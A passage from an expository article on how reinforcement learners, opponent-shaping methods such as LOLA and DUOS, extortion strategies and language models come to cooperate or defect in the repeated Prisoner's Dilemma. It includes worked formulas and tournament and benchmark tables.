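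Whether this happens depends on the starting values. If the agents had valued cooperating after DD at less than 5, mutual defection would never have looked worse than cooperating, and they would have defected forever. If they had valued cooperating after CC at less than 6.5, they could have gone on alternating. Reinforcement learning researchers call high starting values like these optimistic. Optimistic values make an agent keep trying actions until experience has lowered its estimates.

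#### What self-play assumes

In self-play, one table of estimates controls both players. Without exploration, the two copies always make the same move, so the situations CD and DC never arise and the payoffs T and S are never used in an update. The agents defect after CD and DC only because they started out defecting in every situation, not because they learned to punish a lone defection.

The same steps could therefore lead two copies to mutual cooperation in the original table, where Pavlov is not an equilibrium for any γ below 1. The theorem does not cover that case, because Bertrand and colleagues assume that γ is high enough for Pavlov to be an equilibrium. But this possibility suggests that the agents in this part of the proof cooperate for roughly Hofstadter's reason, which is that neither can act differently from the other.

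Exploration breaks the symmetry, since one copy may explore while the other does not. Bertrand and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if the learning rate and the exploration rate are both small enough, the agents very probably still reach Pavlov or lose-shift, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift counts as success here, although it produces cooperation only half the time. They also ran each combination of rates 100 times for 2,000 rounds, starting from optimistic estimates. Cooperation was more common at lower rates, and it never emerged when the agents took the action they estimated to be worse 20% of the time.

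Optimistic estimates are harder to set in a neural network than in a table. The researchers suggest first training the agent against a partner that cooperates at random half the time. The agent learns to defect, but it also learns high value estimates for both actions. With the payoffs above, the estimates are 7.25 for D and 7.05 for C, well above the 5 that mutual defection is worth. These estimates don't meet the theorem's exact conditions, but learning still goes through the same three stages. When the researchers trained a small neural network this way and then let it play itself with declining exploration, it went from always defecting to Pavlov in about 6,000 updates.

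#### Two separate learners

The proofs depend on self-play, so they don't establish how two agents with separate tables behave. Simulations suggest that such agents often cooperate too. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied pairs of separate ε-greedy learners with one round of memory. The agents were more likely to cooperate if they weighted future rewards heavily, explored little and learned slowly. Random fluctuations in learning also made cooperation more likely. According to Bertrand and colleagues, these agents move between several policies rather than settling on one, and on average they mostly play Pavlov.

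Agents that learn separately can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is an equilibrium. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of such agents in many versions of the game. The agents were always patient enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, but in some versions they mostly defected. Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative only if it returns to cooperation after mutual defection and neither agent repeatedly exploits the other, so a pair that had learned grim trigger would not count.

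Part of the explanation is risk. Suppose a player in the original game can choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, and does not know which of the two the other player has chosen. Grim trigger is the better choice if the other player chose it with a probability of at least

(1 − γ)/(3γ − 1)

The required probability is 1 at γ = 1/2, the lowest γ at which cooperation is an equilibrium. It falls to 1/2 at γ = 0.6 and to about 6% at γ = 0.9. The sucker's payoff, S, affects this probability but not the minimum γ for grim trigger. If S were −1, the required probability at γ = 0.6 would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

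Schaefer uses a related measure, based on all four payoffs and γ, to predict where cooperation begins. The boundary between mostly defecting and increasingly cooperative pairs was in the same place whether the agents' starting estimates were optimistic or pessimistic. This need not contradict Bertrand and colleagues, in whose work the starting estimates determine the outcome. Schaefer's agents kept exploring at a constant rate of 1% to 10%, so experience should replace their starting estimates if they play for long enough.

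Schaefer also compared the learners with people who had played the repeated game in laboratories. Across games, the correlation between their cooperation rates was above 0.8. Q-learners therefore tended to cooperate less in the games where people cooperated less, though the correlation doesn't show that the two cooperate equally often or learn in the same way.

### A population that learns at different speeds

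Gradient learners have more difficulty reaching cooperation than Q-learners. Two gradient learners trained against each other usually end up both defecting, even when they can respond to each other's moves. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, explain why and find that a large population can escape mutual defection if its members learn at different speeds.

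The learners play a donation game that repeats forever, without discounting. Each learner adjusts two probabilities. Its reciprocity is the chance that it cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and its forgiveness is the chance that it cooperates after its partner has defected. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a forgiveness of 0. The learners cannot play Pavlov or grim trigger, because those strategies also depend on the player's own last move.

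Whether I gain by cooperating more depends on the gap between my partner's two probabilities, which Wolfe and Plotkin call the degree of reciprocity. Suppose my partner cooperates 90% of the time after I cooperate and 20% of the time after I defect, a gap of 0.7. If I cooperate 10 percentage points more often, my partner will in the long run cooperate 7 points more often. On average this costs me 0.1c per round and brings in 0.07b. For any partner, cooperating more pays only if

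gap > c/b

Players who always cooperate and players who always defect both have a gap of zero, so defecting is the best reply to either. The benefit of cooperating arrives one round later, so if future rounds were discounted by γ, cooperating would be the better reply only when γ times the gap exceeded c/b. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1, so the minimum γ is c/b, as in the earlier table.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with b = 1 and c = 1/2, so cooperating raises a learner's payoff only against an opponent whose gap is above 1/2. The learners started with random strategies. At each step, they all played each other, and then each changed its strategy in the direction that would most increase its own average payoff.

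When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population ended up always defecting and earned close to zero. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and each learner earned nearly 0.5, about the most possible. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates after a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 1/2 here. The gap between these two probabilities is therefore c/b, so the partner earns the same whatever it does, and once everyone plays this strategy, nobody can gain by changing.

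#### Why slow learners matter

Only one in eight random strategies has a gap above 1/2, and the average gap is zero. So at first, every learner gains by lowering both its reciprocity and its forgiveness. Fast learners soon give up both and defect nearly all the time.

This alters the incentives of the slow learners, whose strategies have hardly changed yet. In a population of defectors, a learner almost never meets a partner who has just cooperated, so its reciprocity hardly affects its payoff. Its forgiveness, however, lowers its payoff in nearly every round. Against a population that always defects, the pressure to reduce forgiveness is 999 times as strong as the pressure to reduce reciprocity. Slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but keep much of their reciprocity, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat.

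Learners do better by cooperating with partners like these. If there are enough such partners, the others also gain by becoming more reciprocal, and forgiveness then rises to the level of generous tit-for-tat. If forgiveness rises much further, the gap falls below c/b and some learners begin to exploit the rest, who respond by forgiving less.

With equal learning rates, the population reaches the unforgiving stage with higher average reciprocity than with varied rates, but a lower maximum. The maximum matters more, because two highly reciprocal players can keep cooperation going for a long time. Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at that stage. The population that had learned at varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave everyone the same low rate, and the population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection when they gave it varied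 ones. The varied rates had affected the outcome before that stage, by preserving strategies that the population would otherwise have lost.

The result also held in smaller populations, but less reliably. With 1,000 learners, the payoffs and the spread of learning rates almost completely determined the outcome. With 10, runs with the same settings sometimes ended in cooperation and sometimes in defection. More variation in learning rates allowed cooperation at lower values of b/c, but at some values no amount was enough.

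Each of these learners follows the exact gradient of its payoff against the whole population, while a Q-learner has to estimate values from the rounds it plays. The result comes from a donation game in which each learner adjusts only two probabilities. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that the full set of memory-one strategies includes extortionate ones, which might disrupt the unforgiving stage.

#### Brief encounters and noise

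McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin had already found in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) that selfish learners, who do poorly in the repeated game when they learn in fixed pairs, can reach the highest possible average payoff in a population where partners constantly change. In their model, learners meet at random, two at a time, and each learns only a little from any one encounter. The population can do well without differences in learning rates because two learners seldom meet again, so neither has time to adapt to the other's defections.

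Randomness can also replace variation in learning speed. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all their learners the same rate but added a little noise to each update, the population again ended up close to generous tit-for-tat. Two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, random fluctuations made even isolated pairs more cooperative. Their agents were Q-learners with a full memory of the last round, so they could learn Pavlov, which restores cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. Two players close to tit-for-tat keep defecting after such a round because each copies the other.

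## Learners that influence how the other player learns

Researchers call a gradient learner naive if it updates its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. Such a learner misses possible gains, because its actions now affect what the other player learns to do next. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour or updates to steer the other player's learning. The "opponent" can be any other player, including one the learner would like to cooperate with.

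### One step of foresight

Let V₁ and V₂ be the average payoffs of Row and Column, and let p and q be their probabilities of cooperating. A naive Row changes p by δ · ∂V₁/∂p, where δ is its step size and ∂V₁/∂p is the gradient of its own payoff.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added a prediction of Column's next update. Their method, LOLA, assumes that Column will take one naive step,

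Δq = η · ∂V₂/∂q

where η is Column's step size. Row then tries to raise the payoff it will get after that step, V₁(p, q + Δq). If the step is small, this is approximately

V₁(p, q) + Δq · ∂V₁/∂q

Row's policy affects Δq, because what Column learns depends on how Row plays. Differentiating with respect to p gives the LOLA update:

change in p = δ · [∂V₁/∂p + η · ∂V₁/∂q · ∂²V₂/∂p∂q]

The term that LOLA adds to the naive gradient is how much Row gains when Column cooperates more, multiplied by how much Row's policy changes Column's incentive to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of p on ∂V₁/∂q.

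### Why foresight does not rescue the one-shot game

In the original table, Row's payoff is 1 − p + 4q − pq, so Row gains at a rate of 4 − p when Column cooperates more. Column's own gradient is −(1 + p), which falls by 1 as p rises from 0 to 1. The added term is therefore −η(4 − p), and Row's full gradient is

−(1 + q) − η(4 − p)

Both parts of Row's update are negative, so LOLA moves Row further towards defection than naive learning does. If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and both step sizes are 0.1, a naive Row moves to 0.35 and a LOLA Row moves to 0.315. If we include the effect that Foerster and colleagues ignore, the added term becomes −η(3 − 2p), which is still negative for every p.

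This happens because greed is larger than fear in the original table. The more Row cooperates, the more Column gains by defecting, so Row can slow Column's move towards defection only by cooperating less. In general, the added term has the same sign as fear minus greed. It is zero in the donation game and with the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used (T = 0, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3). With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, fear is larger than greed and the term is η(3 + p), which favours cooperation. But at a step size of 0.1 the term is at most 0.4, too small to offset the naive gradient, which is −1 or lower.

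If Row has no memory, it cooperates equally often whether or not Column has just cooperated, so Column always gains by defecting, though Row can change how much. Predicting Column's learning more accurately would therefore not help Row.

### How LOLA finds tit-for-tat

The result changes if Row can respond to Column's last move. In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, repeated without discounting, Row can adjust its reciprocity r, the chance that it cooperates after Column cooperates, and its forgiveness f, the chance that it cooperates after Column defects. Row adjusts the same two quantities in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations. For simplicity, Column is assumed to cooperate with probability q in every round. Column's gradient with respect to q is then 3(r − f) − 1, so Row can make cooperation better for Column than defection by raising r and lowering f.

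The table shows Row's gradients when r, f and q are all 0.5 and η is 0.1.

| | Naive gradient | Added by LOLA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, r | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Forgiveness, f | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

A naive learner becomes less likely to cooperate, whether the other player has just cooperated or defected, and so moves towards constant defection. A LOLA learner also becomes less likely to cooperate after the other player defects, but it becomes more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperates, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

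Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with full memory-one policies and a discount factor of 0.96. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 of constant mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation, and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average dropped to −1.17, and the naive learners still defected. Nobody had programmed tit-for-tat into the agents, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers were surprised to see it appear.

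LOLA has two weaknesses. It needs the partner's policy, or a model of it fitted to the partner's moves. It also assumes that the partner learns naively, which is wrong if the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other's learning consistent. Another successor, Stable Opponent Shaping, combines LOLA with a more stable form of look-ahead, according to *LOQA* (2024).

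### Extortion

A player with a fixed policy can also steer a learner. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered memory-one strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this to make its player's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other player's gain.

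Suppose Row wants three times Column's gains in the original game. One strategy that enforces this is to cooperate with probability

- 11/13 after both cooperated;
- 1/2 after only Row cooperated;
- 7/26 after only Column cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

Then (Row's average score − 1) = 3 × (Column's average score − 1). For example, if Column always cooperates, Row cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so Row averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 and Column averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91.

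| Column's policy | Row's score | Column's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

Against an extortioner, a player that cares only about its own score does best by always cooperating, although most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. Press and Dyson simulated a player that kept making small changes to its strategy that raised its score, against an extortioner whose gains over mutual defection were five times the player's. In every run, the player reached its best possible score, 1.59, which gave the extortioner 3.94.

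As the multiple grows, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the other player's approaches 1, so the other player has hardly any reason to cooperate. A multiple of 1 gives a fair division, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

A player who understands what the extortioner is doing can also refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Both players lose points when one refuses, but the refusal may persuade the extortioner to settle for less, provided the extortioner can change. The laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* fit this reasoning. People played against computer programs, and extortion earned more than a generous strategy of the same family when the game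 was long enough and the people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Extortion works badly when both players use it. If each tries to gain three times as much as the other, both can succeed only if neither gains anything, so both get 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

### From extortion to cooperation

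LOLA computes how its own policy affects its partner's next update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, instead lets an agent discover by trial and error how its partner learns. The agent plays a long series of games against a learner and tries to maximise its total reward over the series, including the games after the partner has updated. Dharna and colleagues recount that M-FOS agents rediscovered extortion on their own.

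Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied how agents that learn to extort can end up cooperating. The agents played a donation game (b = 2, c = 1) with memory-one policies. Some were naive learners, while others were "learning-aware" and maximised their reward over a series of games, as in M-FOS.

Against naive learners, the learning-aware agents learned to extort, even if they started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion were then trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortion policy rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each agent had a reason to cooperate more.

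Cooperation also emerged when naive and learning-aware agents trained together in one group. The learning-aware agents learned to extort, instead of defecting unconditionally, by playing against naive learners, and they moved from extortion to cooperation by playing against each other. A group of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. These agents update only after a whole series, so within a series they never see each other learn and get no information about how defecting now affects a partner's later policy.

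This account also explains why LOLA leads to cooperation, and when it fails. LOLA predicts a naive update that starts from the partner's current policy. With only a few look-ahead steps, the predicted partner still resembles the real one, which is another LOLA agent. With many, the predicted partner becomes an ordinary naive learner, and LOLA learns to extort it. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents did indeed do badly with many look-ahead steps. To find out why, they froze a policy that LOLA had learned with 20 steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The naive learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other rather than simply defecting.

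These experiments used exact gradients, but real learners have to estimate gradients from sampled games. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of many games at once, so a single move by the other player has only a tiny effect on the update. Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, corrects for this by adding up the small effects over the whole batch. Learning-aware agents defected without the correction, but with it they extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, provided that they had trained in a mixed group.

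Other researchers have confirmed only part of this. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because nobody had released the code. Their version learned to extort naive learners faster than the original, but it failed to reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups, scoring 0.035 on a test for which they had set a pass mark of 0.5.

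### Agents that adapt within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that a group does not need separate naive learners. Their agents are neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round game. The networks' weights change only between games, but each network can still adapt to its partner during a game, which researchers call in-context learning. Each agent can therefore be both a fast learner that others can extort and a slow learner that discovers how to extort.

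The agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against players with random memory-one strategies, without being told which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other trained a network to predict how games unfold and used its predictions to choose better moves. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

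Two changes to the training made them collapse into mutual defection:

- **Training only against another learning agent.** Without a variety of partners, the agents had no reason to learn to adapt during a game.
- **Telling each agent who its partner was.** The agents received the strategy of each memory-one player and a marker for each learning agent, so they no longer had to work it out from the partner's moves.

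The second result is more informative because those agents still met the same mix of partners. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can have a separate policy for that case, and this policy need not adapt, which leaves its partner with nothing to shape. The first comparison is harder to interpret for the prediction method because the researchers also removed the memory-one players from the network's initial training data.

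Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process one stage at a time. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players, and it learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, at first within each game and then also in their weights.

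The last stage was reliable only with the prediction method. Pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The methods also differed in how much the extortioner earned. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 1 in this game. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, while the extortioner using the prediction method earned only about 0.9, which was still more than its partner earned.

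### What each method needs to know

Later methods try to do without some of the information that LOLA needs. LOQA and Advantage Alignment work with estimates of how good each move is for the other player. The advantage of a move is how much better it is than the player's average move in that situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for Advantage Alignment. It adds to an agent's own advantage a term proportional to

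(sum of the agent's own past advantages) × (the other player's advantage now)

This term favours moves that help the other player if earlier moves have turned out well for the agent, and moves that hurt the other player if earlier moves have turned out badly. This produces a form of reciprocity without requiring a model of how the other player updates.

| Method | What it uses about the other player | What it assumes or trains on |
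|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its payoffs, and its policy or a model fitted to its moves | It takes a naive gradient step |
| M-FOS | Its policy after each match; one version uses only its moves | Practice against learners |
| LOQA | Estimates of the value of its actions | It chooses actions by their estimated values |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of its advantages | It chooses actions by their estimated values |
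| COALA-PG | Its moves throughout the series | Practice against naive learners and other shapers |
| DUOS | Its moves in the last match | Practice against copies, learners and fixed strategies |

The methods in the last two rows need the least information after training, but during training they need many simulated partners that learn. What they learn may not carry over to real partners that learn differently. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead presents a method meant to shape what the other player believes. The method improved behaviour in simple controlled games, but its results in games with hidden roles depended heavily on how well the agents estimated values.

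### The DUOS tournament

People designed the update rules of naive learning and LOLA, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the updates. They called the result DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). After each match, the network takes the agent's own record of that match as input and changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The agent starts every series with a random policy, so everything it learns during the series comes from the rule. The researchers first trained the rule to earn as much as possible over a series of 100 matches. The partner was a copy of the agent 40% of the time, a naive learner 40% of the time, and otherwise a player that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected.

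They then held a tournament with the payoffs from the original table. Each pair of methods played series of 50 matches of 20 rounds. The researchers left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reliably reproduce the published results of either method. LOQA passed the test in one of three runs with the settings from its paper and in none with the settings from its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs.

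The entrants included versions of LOLA and POLA that estimate the partner's policy from its moves. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, the successor to LOLA. SHAPER learns over long series, much like M-FOS, and Reciprocator gives its agent extra rewards tied to the other player's returns. The scores are points per round.

| Method | Average against all others | Against a naive learner | The naive learner's score |
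|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| M-FOS, seeing only moves | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | – |
| COALA-PG (rebuilt) | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

DUOS came first although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Part of its lead came from exploiting the naive learner. Without those games, its average would be 1.93 and LOLA's 1.83, so DUOS would still be first, but by less. No method came close to an average of 3, so there was little stable cooperation between different methods.

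#### Against naive learners

In the last match of a series, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the whole series, the naive learner earned 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. This is possible because DUOS keeps changing its policy. After each match, the naive learner moves towards a better reply to the policy DUOS has just used, but DUOS has a different policy by the next match. One of Press and Dyson's extortioners could not keep the naive learner below 1 for long, because the extortioner's policy is fixed and a learner that follows its own payoff will find a way to get at least 1 against it.

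Lee and colleagues checked this by replaying the series with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match. In the last match, the naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 points per round instead of 4.39. DUOS therefore does well because of how its policy changes, and its final policy does poorly when used from the start.

LOLA was much gentler. It earned 2.90 against the naive learner, which earned 2.60, so both were close to the payoff from mutual cooperation.

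#### Against copies and trained exploiters

When DUOS played a copy of itself, both agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, rising to 99.8% by the end, and averaged 2.93 points per round. No other entrant did as well against its own copy, and M-FOS had one of the worst results. The difference may be due more to training partners than to the methods themselves. The M-FOS agents in the tournament had trained only against naive learners, and when the researchers gradually replaced those partners with another M-FOS agent, the two cooperated nearly all the time. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' explanation that agents that meet only naive learners learn to extort and never learn to cooperate with each other.

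An agent that does well against familiar opponents may still be vulnerable to one designed to beat it. Lee and colleagues therefore trained exploiters that could see DUOS's current policy before every match, then trained DUOS further with these exploiters among its partners. A new exploiter, trained from scratch to test the result, earned only about 0.08 points per round more against DUOS than tit-for-tat did. The figure had been 0.11 before the extra training, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The same procedure clearly helped in matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, where it cut the exploiter's advantage from 0.38 to 0.14. DUOS seems hard to exploit in the Prisoners' Dilemma, at least for the kind of exploiter they trained.

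### Choosing a learning rule is also a game

If two owners each choose a learning rule for an agent that plays on their behalf, their choices affect each other's results, so the owners are playing a game too. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the learning game and call the game the agents play the base game.

The table shows a small example from Foerster and colleagues' results. Each entry is the average payoff per round for a pair of rules, with Row's payoff first.

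| | Column's agent learns naively | Column's agent uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Row's agent learns naively | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| Row's agent uses LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice for each owner whatever the other chooses, and both owners do best if both choose it. So the owners' choice of learner is not a Prisoners' Dilemma, although each round their agents play is one. Each owner chooses only once, but that choice determines how their agent responds to the other over many rounds.

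An owner might gain by switching away from LOLA if more learning rules were available. Foerster and colleagues tested a second-order LOLA, which treats its partner as a LOLA learner. It earned −1.17 against ordinary LOLA, while ordinary LOLA earned −1.04 against the same partner, so an owner would gain nothing by switching to it. They noted that a wider search might still find a rule that exploits LOLA.

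A learning equilibrium is a pair of learning algorithms where neither owner can gain by submitting a different one. Clifton and Riché credit the concept to Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003). Two agents can play an equilibrium of the base game without their algorithms forming a learning equilibrium, because an owner might have earned more with an algorithm that led the other agent to play differently. For example, two naive learners can settle on mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but the table shows that either owner would gain by switching to LOLA.

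Among the nine entrants in Lee and colleagues' tournament, DUOS paired with DUOS meets this condition. Against DUOS, an owner gets 2.93 by using DUOS, 2.76 by using LOLA and less by using any other entrant. A naive learner gets only 0.90, so its owner would do better with a program that always defects and never learns. The tournament doesn't show whether a rule that wasn't entered would do better against DUOS than DUOS does. The exploiter test doesn't show this either, because it compared the exploiter with tit-for-tat and not with another DUOS agent.

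Owners can also do badly when they both pick rules that don't give way. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on the Prisoners' Dilemma and then entered it in a tournament of Chicken, where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for a crash. When DUOS played M-FOS, neither gave way, and DUOS averaged 0.11 and M-FOS 0.30. In a separate set of games, a version of DUOS trained on Chicken gave way to M-FOS and scored 0.98, while M-FOS scored 3.87, so each owner would like the other to choose the agent that gives way. The version trained on Chicken was also far easier to exploit for an agent trained to do so.

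A learning equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. Two algorithms that always defect form one, as in the repeated game. Clifton and Riché therefore look for an equilibrium that is also good for the owners together. In their proposal, the owners agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes for both of them, for example by adding up their payoffs. Each agent then learns the policy that maximises this score. If one agent departs from the scheme, the other punishes it for a limited time by trying to minimise its payoff, then returns to cooperating.

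Clifton and Riché proved that following an agreed learning algorithm and punishing departures from it is a learning equilibrium under certain technical conditions, provided that each agent can check whether the other is following the algorithm. If agents see only each other's moves, they have to infer this, and an honest agent that is still learning may look like it is cheating. Clifton and Riché used a statistical test of whether the other agent's recent moves are better explained by its following the scheme or by its not following it. In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, two agents with this test learned to cooperate. When an agent with the test played a naive learner, it detected that the learner was not following the scheme and punished it, and both ended up defecting. Clifton and Riché have no proof that the version with the statistical test is an equilibrium.

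## How language models play the game

The learners in earlier sections started with no information about the payoffs and changed their behaviour in response to reward. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and its training text already includes discussions of the Prisoners' Dilemma. An experimenter describes the payoffs in words, and the model answers with a choice. The points it scores don't change the model, but it can still retaliate in round 4 because the experimenter includes the record of earlier rounds in its prompt. Its tendency to cooperate comes from its training, first on text and then on feedback about its answers.

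Early studies differed on how readily language models cooperate. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 mostly defected, especially after its partner had defected. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) tested models against partners of varying hostility and found the models more forgiving than people.

### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with the original payoffs. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full record of play so far, then asked the model to choose between two letters, such as J and F. The letters and their order varied at random. The sample prompt doesn't tell the model what to aim for.

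Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, although an overview figure in the paper labels them as Prisoners' Dilemma rates. Four of the games are Prisoners' Dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games. The other three involve harvesting a shared resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. The bar game has no dominant action. In one of the Prisoners' Dilemmas, the temptation payoff T is 7, so two players who take turns defecting earn more than two who always cooperate. The pooled rates are therefore only a rough guide to play in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

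The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative for six of the models.

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
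| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most of these models reciprocate. Wolfe and Plotkin call the difference between the two middle columns the degree of reciprocity, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it is 0.88. If we take the pooled rates at face value, a self-interested partner in a long donation game would gain by cooperating with this model whenever c/b is below 0.88. With GPT-5 Nano, the partner would nearly always do better by defecting. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14%) than after its partner defected (22%).

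The models faced different sets of partners. Sixteen of them, mostly small, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger models played only the scripted strategies, and played each one only once per game. The partners of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Nano. Many of the scripted strategies reciprocate, so these rates depend partly on how each model played.

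Different partners can't explain the gap between these two models, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even when its partner had. But they may explain a good part of some smaller gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 points less than the larger Claude models. Affonso suggests that more capable models cooperate more, but Haiku's partners cooperated only half the time. Haiku cooperated in 68.5% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 5.1% after its partner defected, which gives about 37% with the partners it had. With partners who cooperated 72% of the time, the same two rates would give 51%, closing nearly half the gap.

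### Trends across generations

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's. The OpenAI comparison starts with a Mini model and ends with a smaller Nano model, so comparing models of the same class would be fairer.

| Class of model | Versions | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Mini | 4o, 4.1, 5 | 50.3, 38.5, 6.3 |
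| GPT Nano | 4.1, 5 | 15.1, 1.5 |
| GPT, full size | 4.1, 5.3, 5.4 | 53.7, 23.0, 48.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8.3, 28.5, 56.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 3, 3.1 | 56.2, 35.7 |

The small models show opposite trends, but the larger ones don't fit them. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso finds that the developer predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation does. This pattern is clearest among the four large Claude models, whose cooperation rates all fall between 69% and 71.5%, while those of OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Because rates can change this much from one version to the next, they may not hold for models released since mid-2026.

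### The last round

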